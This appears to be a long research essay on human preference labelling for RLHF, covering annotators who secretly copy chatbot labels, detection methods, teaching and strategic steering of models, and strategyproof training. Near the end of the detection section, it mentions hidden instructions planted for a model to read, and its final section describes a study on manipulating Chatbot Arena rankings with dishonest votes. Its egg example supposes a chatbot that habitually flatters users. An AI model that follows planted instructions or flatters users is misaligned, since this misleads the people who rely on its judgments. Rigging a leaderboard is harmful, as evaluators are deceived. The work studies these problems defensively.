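Evidence from commercial projects comes from leaked documents and interviews, and none of it shows how often annotators use language models. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal Scale AI documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary of the story, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents describe a flood of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to screen submissions with ZeroGPT, a detector of machine-written text.

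Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid and some who were caught came back by disguising their location. The programme often called for advanced degrees, but a former manager said nobody checked whether workers had them. A Scale AI spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received any data.

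The documents show that Scale AI knew about machine-written work, but they don't show how much of it reached Google. They also don't show how many preference labels were involved, because "thought processes" are written explanations rather than labels. The company's judgments about cheating were sometimes wrong. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that labelled some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

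The journalist Joseph Cox has more recently reported on work much closer to preference labelling. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real ChatGPT prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. A week later, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said this happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work.

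The people who review contractors' work had internal instructions to look for an overall pattern that suggested AI use, including repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They were not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable, or to tell contractors what had aroused suspicion. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

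### Why clicks are harder to check

All these methods depend heavily on annotators submitting written text. If an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks "A", they paste nothing into the form and leave no text for a classifier to check.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of 100 such researchers, 44 had noticed workers using models. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of them. Only speed can be checked when workers click on an answer without writing anything, and it may be misleading. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the people they flagged took a median of ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference could be due to chance.

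Some projects, such as NVIDIA's, also ask annotators for written reasons, which reviewers can examine. But a reason of 10 to 50 words gives a classifier very little text to analyze. Detecting a machine-written reason also does not show that the label came from a machine, because an annotator can choose an answer personally and have a chatbot write the justification.

The rates of chatbot use for written work may overstate how often annotators get their labels from a chatbot. A chatbot saves several minutes on a summary, but an annotator who only wants to finish a comparison can click at random, which is quicker than copying two long answers into a chatbot.

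Some evidence suggests that people use models for writing and then answer multiple-choice questions carelessly. Xu and Malkin's survey included a simple multiple-choice question about a paragraph participants had just read. Only 67% of the people flagged for model use answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Three chatbots all answered it correctly, so the flagged people had probably answered it themselves. The comparison is not a fair test of model users, however, because 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the others came from Prolific.

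The keystroke study, which used only Prolific, found something similar. People who outsourced their writing outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but their answers to related questionnaire items were less consistent.

An employer that checks labels against an expert's gives annotators a reason to consult a chatbot instead of clicking at random, because random clicks fail the check but a good model's choices will often pass. Low pay and short deadlines add to the temptation, especially when the answers are long or technical.

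### How copied labels raise agreement

Suppose that two people agree on 65% of pairs, a person and a model on 70%, and two models on 90%. If 30% of all labels come from models, two labels on the same pair will both come from models 9% of the time, from a person and a model 42% of the time, and from two people 49% of the time. Overall agreement is then

0.09 × 90% + 0.42 × 70% + 0.49 × 65% ≈ 69%

A developer would see agreement rise from 65% to 69% and might conclude that the annotators had become more careful. The table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest rates that Xu and Malkin's main comparison found for written work.

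| Labels from models | Overall agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0.30 |
| 8% | 66% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 69% | 0.39 |
| 84% | 84% | 0.68 |

The assumed rate of agreement between models, 90% of pairs, is at the low end of what Jin and colleagues observed. A person can also agree more often with a model than with another person, as assumed here. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, found that GPT-4's preference labels had a stronger statistical relationship with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other.

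Higher agreement might reflect better labels. If every pair has a better answer and annotators make independent errors, annotators who agree with each other 65% of the time are each right 77% of the time. A model that agrees with them 70% of the time would be right 87% of the time, so copying it would make their labels more accurate.

Two models that were each right on 87% of pairs and made independent errors would agree on only 77% of pairs. If they agree on 90%, they must make many of the same mistakes, and collecting more labels would not remove that shared bias. If annotators copy 30% of their labels from a model, at least two of three annotators will have used one on 22% of pairs, and the models will usually decide the majority vote on those pairs.

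If people disagree because their tastes differ, copying language models' answers replaces minority preferences with the models' choices, yet the resulting labels look as if the annotators had taken more care.

Written work shows the same mix of better quality and less variety. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for those it attributed to people. The summaries attributed to a model were also much more alike.

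Other quality checks have the same weakness. An annotator who consults the same model each time will probably give the same label when a pair reappears, and so seem to have a stable preference. The agreement rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published up to 2022 are almost certainly free of this problem because they predate ChatGPT, but later rates may be affected.

### Looking for copied labels

Zhang, Pang and colleagues developed a method that requires only clicks from annotators. The employer has a model label the pairs, then checks whether annotators agree with one another more than the model's labels would explain.

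Suppose people choose answer A on 70% of the pairs where the employer's model prefers A. If two people's choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on 58% of these pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). Suppose they actually agree on 65%, which is 7 points more than the model's labels explain. An annotator who copies the same model always chooses A on these pairs, and so agrees with another person 70% of the time. That is higher than 65%, but the model's labels explain all of it.

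The researchers tested this on a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by four people recruited through Prolific. They replaced some annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or mostly gave the most common label. They measured how often a genuine annotator scored higher than a cheat. The new method averaged 85%, while simple agreement averaged 65% and did worse than guessing in some trials.

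The method works best when the employer uses the same model as the cheating annotators. In the example above, suppose an annotator copies a different model, which matches the employer's on only 90% of these pairs but still agrees with other people 70% of the time. The employer's labels then explain only 66 of those 70 percentage points, and the remaining 4 make the annotator look more like someone who labels without a model. The method also works less well on annotators who form their own opinion and then let a model influence it.

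Zhang, Pang and colleagues did not estimate how many of the original annotators had used models. They treated all the annotators in the dataset as genuine, but acknowledged that some might not be.

A more direct measurement would use pairs on which models reliably make a choice that people rarely make. Suppose supervised annotators choose answer B on 20% of such pairs, and popular chatbots choose it on 95%. If unsupervised annotators choose B on 26%, about 8% of their labels probably come from chatbots, since (26 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 0.08. The estimate would be too high if the unsupervised annotators were more careless, so the experimenter would also need pairs on which models and people agree, to measure carelessness.

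Xu and Malkin mention two other methods, which they did not test. Researchers can hide instructions in the page that a model will read but a person won't see. On a preference task, the hidden instruction could be to choose the worse answer. Researchers can also require annotators to record their screens, though someone could still consult a chatbot on a phone. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that screen monitoring and identity checks of workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform led to five privacy complaints in Europe, which the company rejects.

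### When annotators may consult a model

Some projects openly allow annotators to use models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked the labels of existing comparisons. They could consult search engines, general chatbots and specialised models for mathematics or code. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and a model to run code and confirm that it worked. They could not leave the whole decision to a model and remained responsible for the final label.

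The researchers compared three ways of labelling, with the same annotators using each one on a different set of pairs. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and averaged its scores across several standard tests. The starting model scored 71.0.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a model's description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
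| Also the full rules, search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The sets of pairs differed in quality. Before the experiment, reward models trained on them had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The annotators who produced the last group of labels had search engines and stricter rules as well as chatbots, and the experiment can't separate the effects of each. Annotators may also have spent longer on each pair when they had more tools.

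Leaving the work entirely to models helped much less. In a related comparison, filtering the data with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by human annotators, who were allowed to use tools, raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues at Skywork suggest that their AI judges may not have been good enough, and newer ones might do better. Still, the result is a reason to distinguish an annotator who uses a chatbot to check an answer from one who copies its verdict.

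That distinction can be hard to maintain in practice. An annotator who follows the rules and believes the final judgment is their own may still defer to the model, as the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study tended to do when an AI assistant gave a verdict.

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. In Coyne's terms, using a chatbot to check the dose of a medicine can help an annotator supply accurate evidence. But if the developer wants to learn what people in a particular community find offensive, a chatbot's opinion is not evidence of what those people think, even when the annotator is allowed to ask for it.

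## Do annotators choose labels to teach the model?

Annotators who judge the answers themselves may choose a label for what the model will learn from it, as a teacher would, and not only to report which answer is better. People who train a virtual dog seem to adjust their rewards to its progress, but nobody appears to have tested whether annotators teach when they label a language model's answers. Teaching is probably uncommon in ordinary paid annotation, which lacks most of what a teacher needs.

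### Training a virtual dog

The best evidence on how people teach with rewards comes from *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), which examines how people expect a learner to respond to a reward. People might use rewards as incentives, arranged so that a learner who maximizes its reward will behave as intended, or as messages meaning "that was right", which the learner has to interpret.

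Participants trained a virtual dog to cross a square of nine tiles and enter a house in the far corner. The correct route followed a path two tiles up and then two tiles right. The other four tiles were garden, which the dog had to avoid. After each move, participants responded on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

Treating points as incentives leads to different results from treating them as messages if the dog can walk in circles. Suppose someone gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. The dog goes up, up and right along the path, then down through two garden tiles, and left to where it started. Four of these moves are correct, including the one that leaves the garden, and two are wrong, so each lap earns 4 − 2 = 2 points. A dog that interprets the points as messages can work out the way to the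 house, but one that only wants points will keep circling and never go in.

In the first experiment, participants judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog. They also said which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would find worthwhile. According to those answers, 36 of the 39 participants gave feedback that would encourage a dog to walk in circles. The six-move lap earned an average of 1.2 points.

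In later experiments, participants trained a single dog that improved over several days regardless of what they did. As the days passed, they gave smaller rewards for the same correct moves. After seven perfect days, the average reward for a correct move along the path had roughly halved, to about 0.4.

Finally, 540 people trained software learners that responded to their feedback. Participants taught the learners that interpreted feedback as messages, but usually failed with learners that maximised it, which stayed on the path collecting praise instead of entering the house. A simulated trainer was able to teach these learners by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing wrong turns. But participants did not reduce their rewards for moves along the path when a learner exploited those rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy.

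People who receive punishment seem to think about it in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones.

However, someone with no interest in teaching could produce the same loops by honestly reporting whether each move was right. The shrinking rewards are better evidence of teaching, because the moves stayed the same while the dog's record improved. Under COACH, the older method that measures an action against the learner's usual level, feedback would shrink in the same way. But participants may also have grown tired of praising the dog.

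It is even harder to tell from preference labels whether annotators mean their feedback as an incentive or a message. Ho and colleagues point out that the two look the same when a task involves a single choice, such as pressing a lever once, and most preference labels concern single answers. The researchers also did not describe any of the learners they tested as AI.

### Judging the result or the decision

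Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied whether developers could get people to choose in the way a training algorithm assumes they do. They did not set out to study whether people choose labels to teach the model. Participants compared pairs of short drives by a vehicle on a grid rather than chatbot answers.

They compared two main models of how people choose. Under the partial return model, people prefer the drive that collects more points. Under the regret model, they prefer the drive whose decisions lose fewer points compared with the best possible driving:

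regret = best total from the start − (points collected + best total from where the drive ends)

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Two vehicles start five moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 45, and each makes three moves. Vehicle A turns away to pick up two coins and ends six moves from the destination. Its score so far is −1 and it can still earn 44, so its regret is 45 − (−1 + 44) = 2. Vehicle B drives straight towards the destination and ends two moves away. Its score so far is −3 and it can still earn 48, so its regret is 0.

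Both models use these numbers in the formula used for reward models. The partial return model predicts that 88% of people will choose A, while the regret model predicts that 88% will choose B.

The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules and then tried three ways of influencing their choices. They displayed each drive's points or regret, trained people to calculate one of these and choose by it, or changed the question. The changed question replaced the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows how often people chose the drive that the target model favoured, with and without each intervention.

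| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then labelling a different task | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Training moved people's choices by up to 26 percentage points. Changing the question moved them 10 points towards partial return but barely moved them towards regret, perhaps because many people already chose by regret. The 10-point shift is uncertain, since each group had nine people and the statistical tests treated every choice as a separate observation. In a follow-up with less predictable movement, changing the question had no significant effect on how often people chose the drive that the target model favoured.

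Without any intervention, people's choices fitted regret better than partial return in all four comparisons. They seem to have judged the driver's decisions more than the points collected, much as the dog trainers rewarded right moves. This isn't evidence of teaching, though, because regret compares a drive with the best possible one, not with what the driver usually does. Someone who judges by regret would therefore label the same drives the same way whether the driver was a beginner or an expert.

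A survey after one of the training experiments suggests that people can follow a rule without fully accepting it. People trained on partial return chose the drive with more points 86% of the time. Asked how often they agreed that this drive was better, they gave an average answer of 4.8 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.6 for people trained on regret. Trained annotators may likewise be reporting their employer's standard rather than their own.

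The percentages don't carry over to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between these models mostly disappear when a language model gives a single answer. The effect of training and wording could still carry over.

### When a learner misreads a teacher

If some annotators choose labels to teach the model and others report their preferences, developers have to decide how to interpret labels from both groups. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied this problem for robots that learn by watching people.

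In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to use either surface, but a teacher always uses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If it is not allowed, both people use the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that the grass is equally likely to be open or off limits, and then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just walking, the probability that the grass is open falls to

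(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

If the robot assumes that the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero. When the person is actually an ordinary walker, this assumption makes the robot certain of a conclusion that is wrong a third of the time. The opposite mistake, treating a teacher as an ordinary walker, only leaves the robot less certain than it could be.

Milli and Dragan proved that this holds generally when the person and the robot want the same outcome. From best to worst, the combinations are:

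1. a teacher, and a robot that assumes teaching
2. a teacher, and a robot that does not
3. a person who is not teaching, and a robot that does not assume teaching
4. a person who is not teaching, and a robot that assumes teaching

The proof is short. A robot does best when its assumption about the person is correct, which puts 1 above 2 and 3 above 4. Teaching, by definition, helps a robot that takes people literally, or at least does no harm, which puts 2 above 3. (Some of the combinations can tie.)

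They then used data from 60 Mechanical Turk workers who walked through a grid where some colours of tile lost them points. Some workers earned a bonus only for their own moves, while others also earned one for the points scored by a learner who would watch them. Robots designed to treat the moves as teaching did no better than literal robots, even when the workers had a reason to teach. Only 70% of those workers behaved more like the teachers in the researchers' model than like people who were just walking. This explained only part of the robots' poor performance, so people must also have taught in ways the model did not capture.

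Standard reward models treat a label as a literal report of which answer the annotator thinks is better, since the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for teaching. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that this is the safer assumption, but they concern demonstrations, in which a teacher can often choose a more informative route without choosing a worse one. Annotators can choose only between the two answers they see, so unless the answers are tied, teaching can change the label only if the annotator picks the answer they think is worse. It's not obvious that this helps the model.

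Some methods assume that annotators are trying to teach the model. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) describes an algorithm that treats people as teachers and uses what they choose to mention about two examples as a clue to which features matter. This is an assumption built into the algorithm, not a finding about annotators.

### A teacher and a reporter label the same pair

Suppose a chatbot opens 95% of its answers with flattery. A user asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A begins "What a wonderful question!" and gives times for soft-boiled and hard-boiled eggs. Answer B has no flattery but gives the time only for hard-boiled eggs. Two annotators both think the extra information adds 2 points and the flattery subtracts 1, so they agree that A is better by 1 point.

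One annotator reports this judgment and chooses A. The other wants to break the chatbot's habit, so they deduct 3 points for the flattery when choosing a label. That puts A behind by 1 point, and they choose B. If the chatbot rarely flattered anyone, there would be no habit to correct and both annotators would choose A.

The second annotator's label counts as teaching if the employer also wants less flattery, and as strategic steering if the employer likes the flattery.

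Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators who report would choose A 73% of the time, and those who teach would choose it 27% of the time. With enough other pairs to separate the effect of flattery from that of information, a reward model would learn to subtract 1 point for flattery from the reporters' labels and 3 points from the teachers' labels.

The exaggeration may be unnecessary. With the penalty λ = 0.1 from earlier examples, even an honest deduction of 1 point multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−1/0.1), or about 1/22,000. In theory, flattery would drop from 95% of answers to less than 0.1%. Real training may stop well short of this, so a teacher's exaggeration could still speed up learning.

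Teaching can also backfire. From this pair alone, a reward model can't distinguish a preference for less flattery from a preference for less information. The teacher's labels can also go out of date. If the developer reuses them for a later chatbot that doesn't flatter, the 3-point penalty remains, and the new chatbot might be too curt with a user who shares good news. The reporter's labels would not have this problem, because they didn't depend on the old chatbot's usual behavior.

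### What a teacher needs

An annotator who chooses labels to teach the model must know what the model usually does and what it should do instead, and must expect the label to have an effect. Paid annotators rarely meet all three conditions.

Ho and colleagues' participants watched one dog for days and judged its ability accurately, with an average correlation of 0.95 between their ratings and its true ability. Annotators usually see one pair of answers at a time, and they cannot tell from a single flattering opening whether a model habitually flatters. In NVIDIA's project, each annotator judged few pairs, and the two answers came from different models. Anthropic's early crowdworkers talked to the model themselves, so they could have noticed its habits, but not how any one label changed it.

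The closest match to ordinary annotation is the dog experiment in which every move came from a different dog. Participants still gave feedback that made sense as messages, but they could not follow any one dog's progress, so they could equally have been reporting on each move.

The easiest thing for employers to tell annotators is what the model should do. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), crowd annotators compared video clips of software agents and chose the one that was "more helpful for achieving the goal of the agent". An expert gave them five worked examples for each task, and the researchers asked them to play the Atari games for at least ten minutes before judging clips of them. A good chatbot answer is harder to define. Guidelines as detailed as NVIDIA's help, but they describe good answers in general rather than the faults that training should correct in a particular model. In Coyne's outline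 of RLHF, annotators rank outputs by some set of criteria, which amounts to asking them to report which outputs best meet those criteria.

Annotators also have little reason to expect that they will see a label's effect or benefit from it. Ho and colleagues told participants who trained a single dog that their bonus depended on how well the dog later performed alone. An annotator's pay is more likely to depend on speed or on passing checks, and the teacher who picks answer B could fail a check that expects A. Some of Google's raters did not know where their feedback went, and there seems to be little public information about what other employers tell annotators. What people believe about how their feedback is used can matter, since participants in ultimatum game experiments changed their choices when they thought an AI would learn from those choices.

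An experimenter could supply the missing conditions one at a time. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) describes an experiment in which people taught a robot with and without signals showing what it had learned. For preference labels, the experimenter could show annotators some of the model's recent answers.

The experimenter could test for teaching directly by giving every annotator the egg answers and mentioning that some chatbots flatter too much. One group would learn that the model in training has this habit, a second that it does not, and a third that nobody will use their labels for training. If annotators choose labels to teach the model, the first group should choose B more often than the other two. The experimenter should also ask annotators which answer they personally think is better, because the information might change their opinions and not just their labels.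 Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share choosing B would take about 390 people per group if each labelled one pair.

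## Do annotators choose labels to steer the model? The ultimatum game experiments

People sometimes change their choices when they know an AI will learn from them. In bargaining experiments, people who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers of money more often than other participants did, even when they would never meet the AI. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with preference labels. It is also unclear whether the participants were steering the AI or giving a sincere view of how it should behave.

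### Turning down money to train an AI

The ultimatum game has two players. The proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

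In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool had people from Prolific play 24 rounds as the responder. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. Of the 213 participants analysed, 110 learned at the start that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. Every round, they also saw a reminder, a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 were not told about any training.

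Participants who were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers than those who were not. The difference was about 0.36 standard deviations, calculated from the published test result (p = 0.01). The two groups did not differ on fair offers. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no clear difference.

Rejecting offers cost participants real money, but not much. The researchers picked one round at random and paid a bonus of 5% of what the participant had earned in it. If every amount came up equally often, 12 of the 24 offers were unfair and averaged $2. Someone who rejected them all, instead of accepting them all, gave up an expected

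12/24 × $2 × 5% = 5 cents

Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake.

Participants may also have expected to get the money back. The bonus was due to rise to 15% in the later session, so an AI that had learned to make better offers would have earned them more. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 335 people in three groups. One group trained an AI that they would play against later, another trained an AI that only other people would play against, and a control group was told nothing about training.

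Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ detectably from each other. Unlike in the first experiment, they also rejected more fair offers, mainly those of $4. They may have held the AI to a higher standard and considered $4 out of $10 too little.

The design does not rule out other explanations. Only the training groups saw the webcam, which may have made them feel watched and so more inclined to act on principle. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted a fair AI and tried to help them get one.

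### After the training ended

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants again changed their behaviour to train the AI, whether or not they could benefit. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI, and says the results were very similar.

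The researchers then invited participants back to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour, which Treiman and colleagues call a habit. If participants had rejected offers only to influence the AI, they should have stopped. But the first session may also have made them think about what they considered fair, and they may have kept that view. Either way, annotators who have once labelled with training in mind may keep judging that way when their labels serve another purpose.

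In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool changed the AI's role from making offers to responding to them. Some participants would make offers to this AI in a later session. If it learned to accept $2, they could offer it $2 and keep $8. A selfish participant should therefore have accepted low offers, both for the immediate money and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that they relied more on intuition than on calculation. This is evidence that participants weren't steering the AI for their own profit, though they could still have been trying to make it fair at their own expense.

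The most recent experiments suggest that many people ignore the information that an AI is learning from them. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some participants choose whether to allow AI training and whether to read how the training would use their data. Most agreed without reading, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

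This weakens the idea that participants changed their behaviour only because they felt watched, since those who agreed without reading also knew that an AI would learn from them. But participants chose whether to read, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. Annotators who know only from their contract that their labels train a model may likewise label as if they did not know.

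### Steering, teaching or a sincere answer

Suppose a participant would be happy to take $2 but rejects it so that the AI won't learn that $2 is acceptable. The rejection is false as a report that they would rather have nothing than $2, but sincere as a judgment that $2 out of $10 is unfair. The control group had little reason to consider anything except whether they wanted the money. Participants who were training an AI may have treated each offer as a question about how an AI should behave, and answered it honestly.

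Someone who considers $4 fair but rejects it to make the AI offer $5 is steering the model by misrepresenting their own standard. Participants in the second experiment may have rejected $4 more often for this reason, or because they really thought it was unfair. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask participants separately which offers an AI ought to make and compare the answers with their choices.

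Participants may also have been teaching the AI. The researchers never said what they wanted it to learn, or how it would learn, so the experiments can't separate teaching from steering.

Kool has given two explanations of the participants' motives. He told TRIADS that people in the first experiment realised it was "worth it to give up a little bit of money now" to gain in the next session. After the 2024 experiments, he suggested in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the task may just have brought out people's tendency to reject unfair offers, and that "they may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The researchers had not asked participants for their reasons.

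The later results fit the second explanation better, because participants kept rejecting unfair offers both when there was no AI to influence and when a tougher AI would have cost them money. The mention of training may have made participants think more about fairness and form their preference on that basis. Their choices would then be closer to reports of a constructed preference than to strategic attempts to steer the model.

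The effect could be smaller for preference labels than in the ultimatum game. In the game, a participant's wish for money conflicts with their idea of fairness, and training an AI gives them a reason to put fairness first. An annotator usually earns the same whichever answer they choose, and the instructions already ask them to judge what a chatbot should say. The results probably apply best where an annotator's private taste differs from public standards. For example, an annotator might enjoy a crude joke but choose the politer answer when reminded that the chatbot will talk to everyone.

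### How exaggeration pays

Annotators who do want to steer can gain by exaggerating. Suppose two annotators disagree about how many borderline requests a chatbot should refuse. One wants it to refuse a share of 0.6 and the other a share of 0.2. If both are honest and the system averages their reports, it will refuse 0.4. But if the one who wants 0.6 reports 1.0, the average becomes

(1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6

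which is exactly what that annotator wanted.

The other annotator can respond by reporting 0, which brings the average down to 0.5. Neither can then get closer to what they want by changing their report. The developer sees one annotator who apparently wants every borderline request refused and another who wants none refused, and can't recover their real views.

Annotators who compare answers can exaggerate in much the same way as people who report a number. Someone who actually prefers the refusal in 60% of borderline pairs can choose it in all of them.

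Using the median, or middle value, removes this incentive. If three annotators want 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the median is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 if the third annotator reports 1.0 instead. The average would rise from 0.37 to 0.5. But the median also discards honest information about how strongly the third annotator disagrees with the others.

### What strategyproof RLHF costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically. It assumes that each annotator labels a fixed set of pairs and wants the trained model to suit their own preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The developer wants to maximise the annotators' average satisfaction.

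Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. An example adapted from their appendix shows why. One annotator values only detail and another values only warmth. A balanced answer style scores 0.5 on each quality, while a dry style scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, the balanced style wins because its total for the two annotators is 1.0, compared with 0.75 for the dry style.

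Suppose the annotator who values detail labels as if they disliked warmth just as strongly. The balanced style then seems worth nothing to them, so its apparent total falls to 0.5 and the dry style wins. The dishonest annotator's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, one strategic annotator among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But preventing all such manipulation can be just as damaging. With k annotators, every fully strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. For a group of 40 annotators, as at OpenAI, that would be 2.5%.

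The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. In the form used here, it states that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. A developer who always follows one annotator may get a model that everyone else dislikes, while a developer limited to two options may find that both are nearly worthless to everyone. These are worst cases, and a group whose members largely agree would lose much less.

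Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that leaves annotators a small incentive to misreport their preferences. The developer estimates each annotator's preferences separately, as a weight for every feature of an answer, such as detail or warmth. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs each annotator labels.

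The method can still fall short of the best possible average satisfaction. With d features, and leaving out constants and a factor for how well the labelled pairs cover the possible answers, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The term √(d/k) comes from using medians instead of averages, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The term k√(d/n) comes from errors in estimating each annotator's preferences, and it grows with the number of annotators. A developer who doubled the number of annotators would need four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep this second term constant.

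Many projects don't collect enough labels from each annotator for this. NVIDIA's data, for example, has 20 to 30 judgments per annotator, which is hardly enough to estimate one person's preferences. The guarantees also require that the developer can adjust every feature independently, but features often occur together, as when a more detailed answer is also longer.

### Music players and leaderboards

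Some evidence suggests that people try to influence algorithms outside bargaining games. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. They told half the participants that an algorithm would use their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half only that the study would find out what music people like in general. The songs were random for everyone.

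Participants who expected recommendations clicked "like" or "dislike" on 3.6 more songs per five-minute session and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. The difference in songs rated was larger among people who used music recommendation services more than once a week (4.7) than among those who used them less often (1.5), as one would expect if people put in more effort when they have more to gain.

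The researchers also varied what participants believed the algorithm was tracking. Those who thought it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked listening time. The listening-time group also used the buttons less than people who were told nothing about what the algorithm tracked. Since the listening-time instructions mentioned neither button, participants were not merely doing what the instructions hinted at.

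Most of what Cen and colleagues observed could be people communicating their tastes more actively, since participants who click "like" more often may be doing so for songs they do like. The evidence of misreporting comes from a survey afterwards, in which nearly half of the participants described trying to influence the algorithms they use in daily life. Some said they ignored things they liked so that the algorithm would not show them too many similar ones.

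Paid annotators are more like the participants who were helping to find out what people in general like. Those participants also knew that someone would learn from their behaviour, but they would get nothing back, and they gave less feedback.

Treiman and colleagues also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, as a case in which users intentionally trained an AI to be racist and sexist. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of its release in 2016. Unlike most paid annotators, Tay's users could see the results almost immediately.

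The evidence on public leaderboards comes mostly from simulations. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on anonymous answers, but researchers at Google and four universities found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025). Using an offline copy of the site, they estimated that it would take about 700 dishonest votes to move the second-ranked model, which already had about 20,000 votes, to first place, and about 3,100 to do the same for the fifth-ranked model, which had about 48,000.

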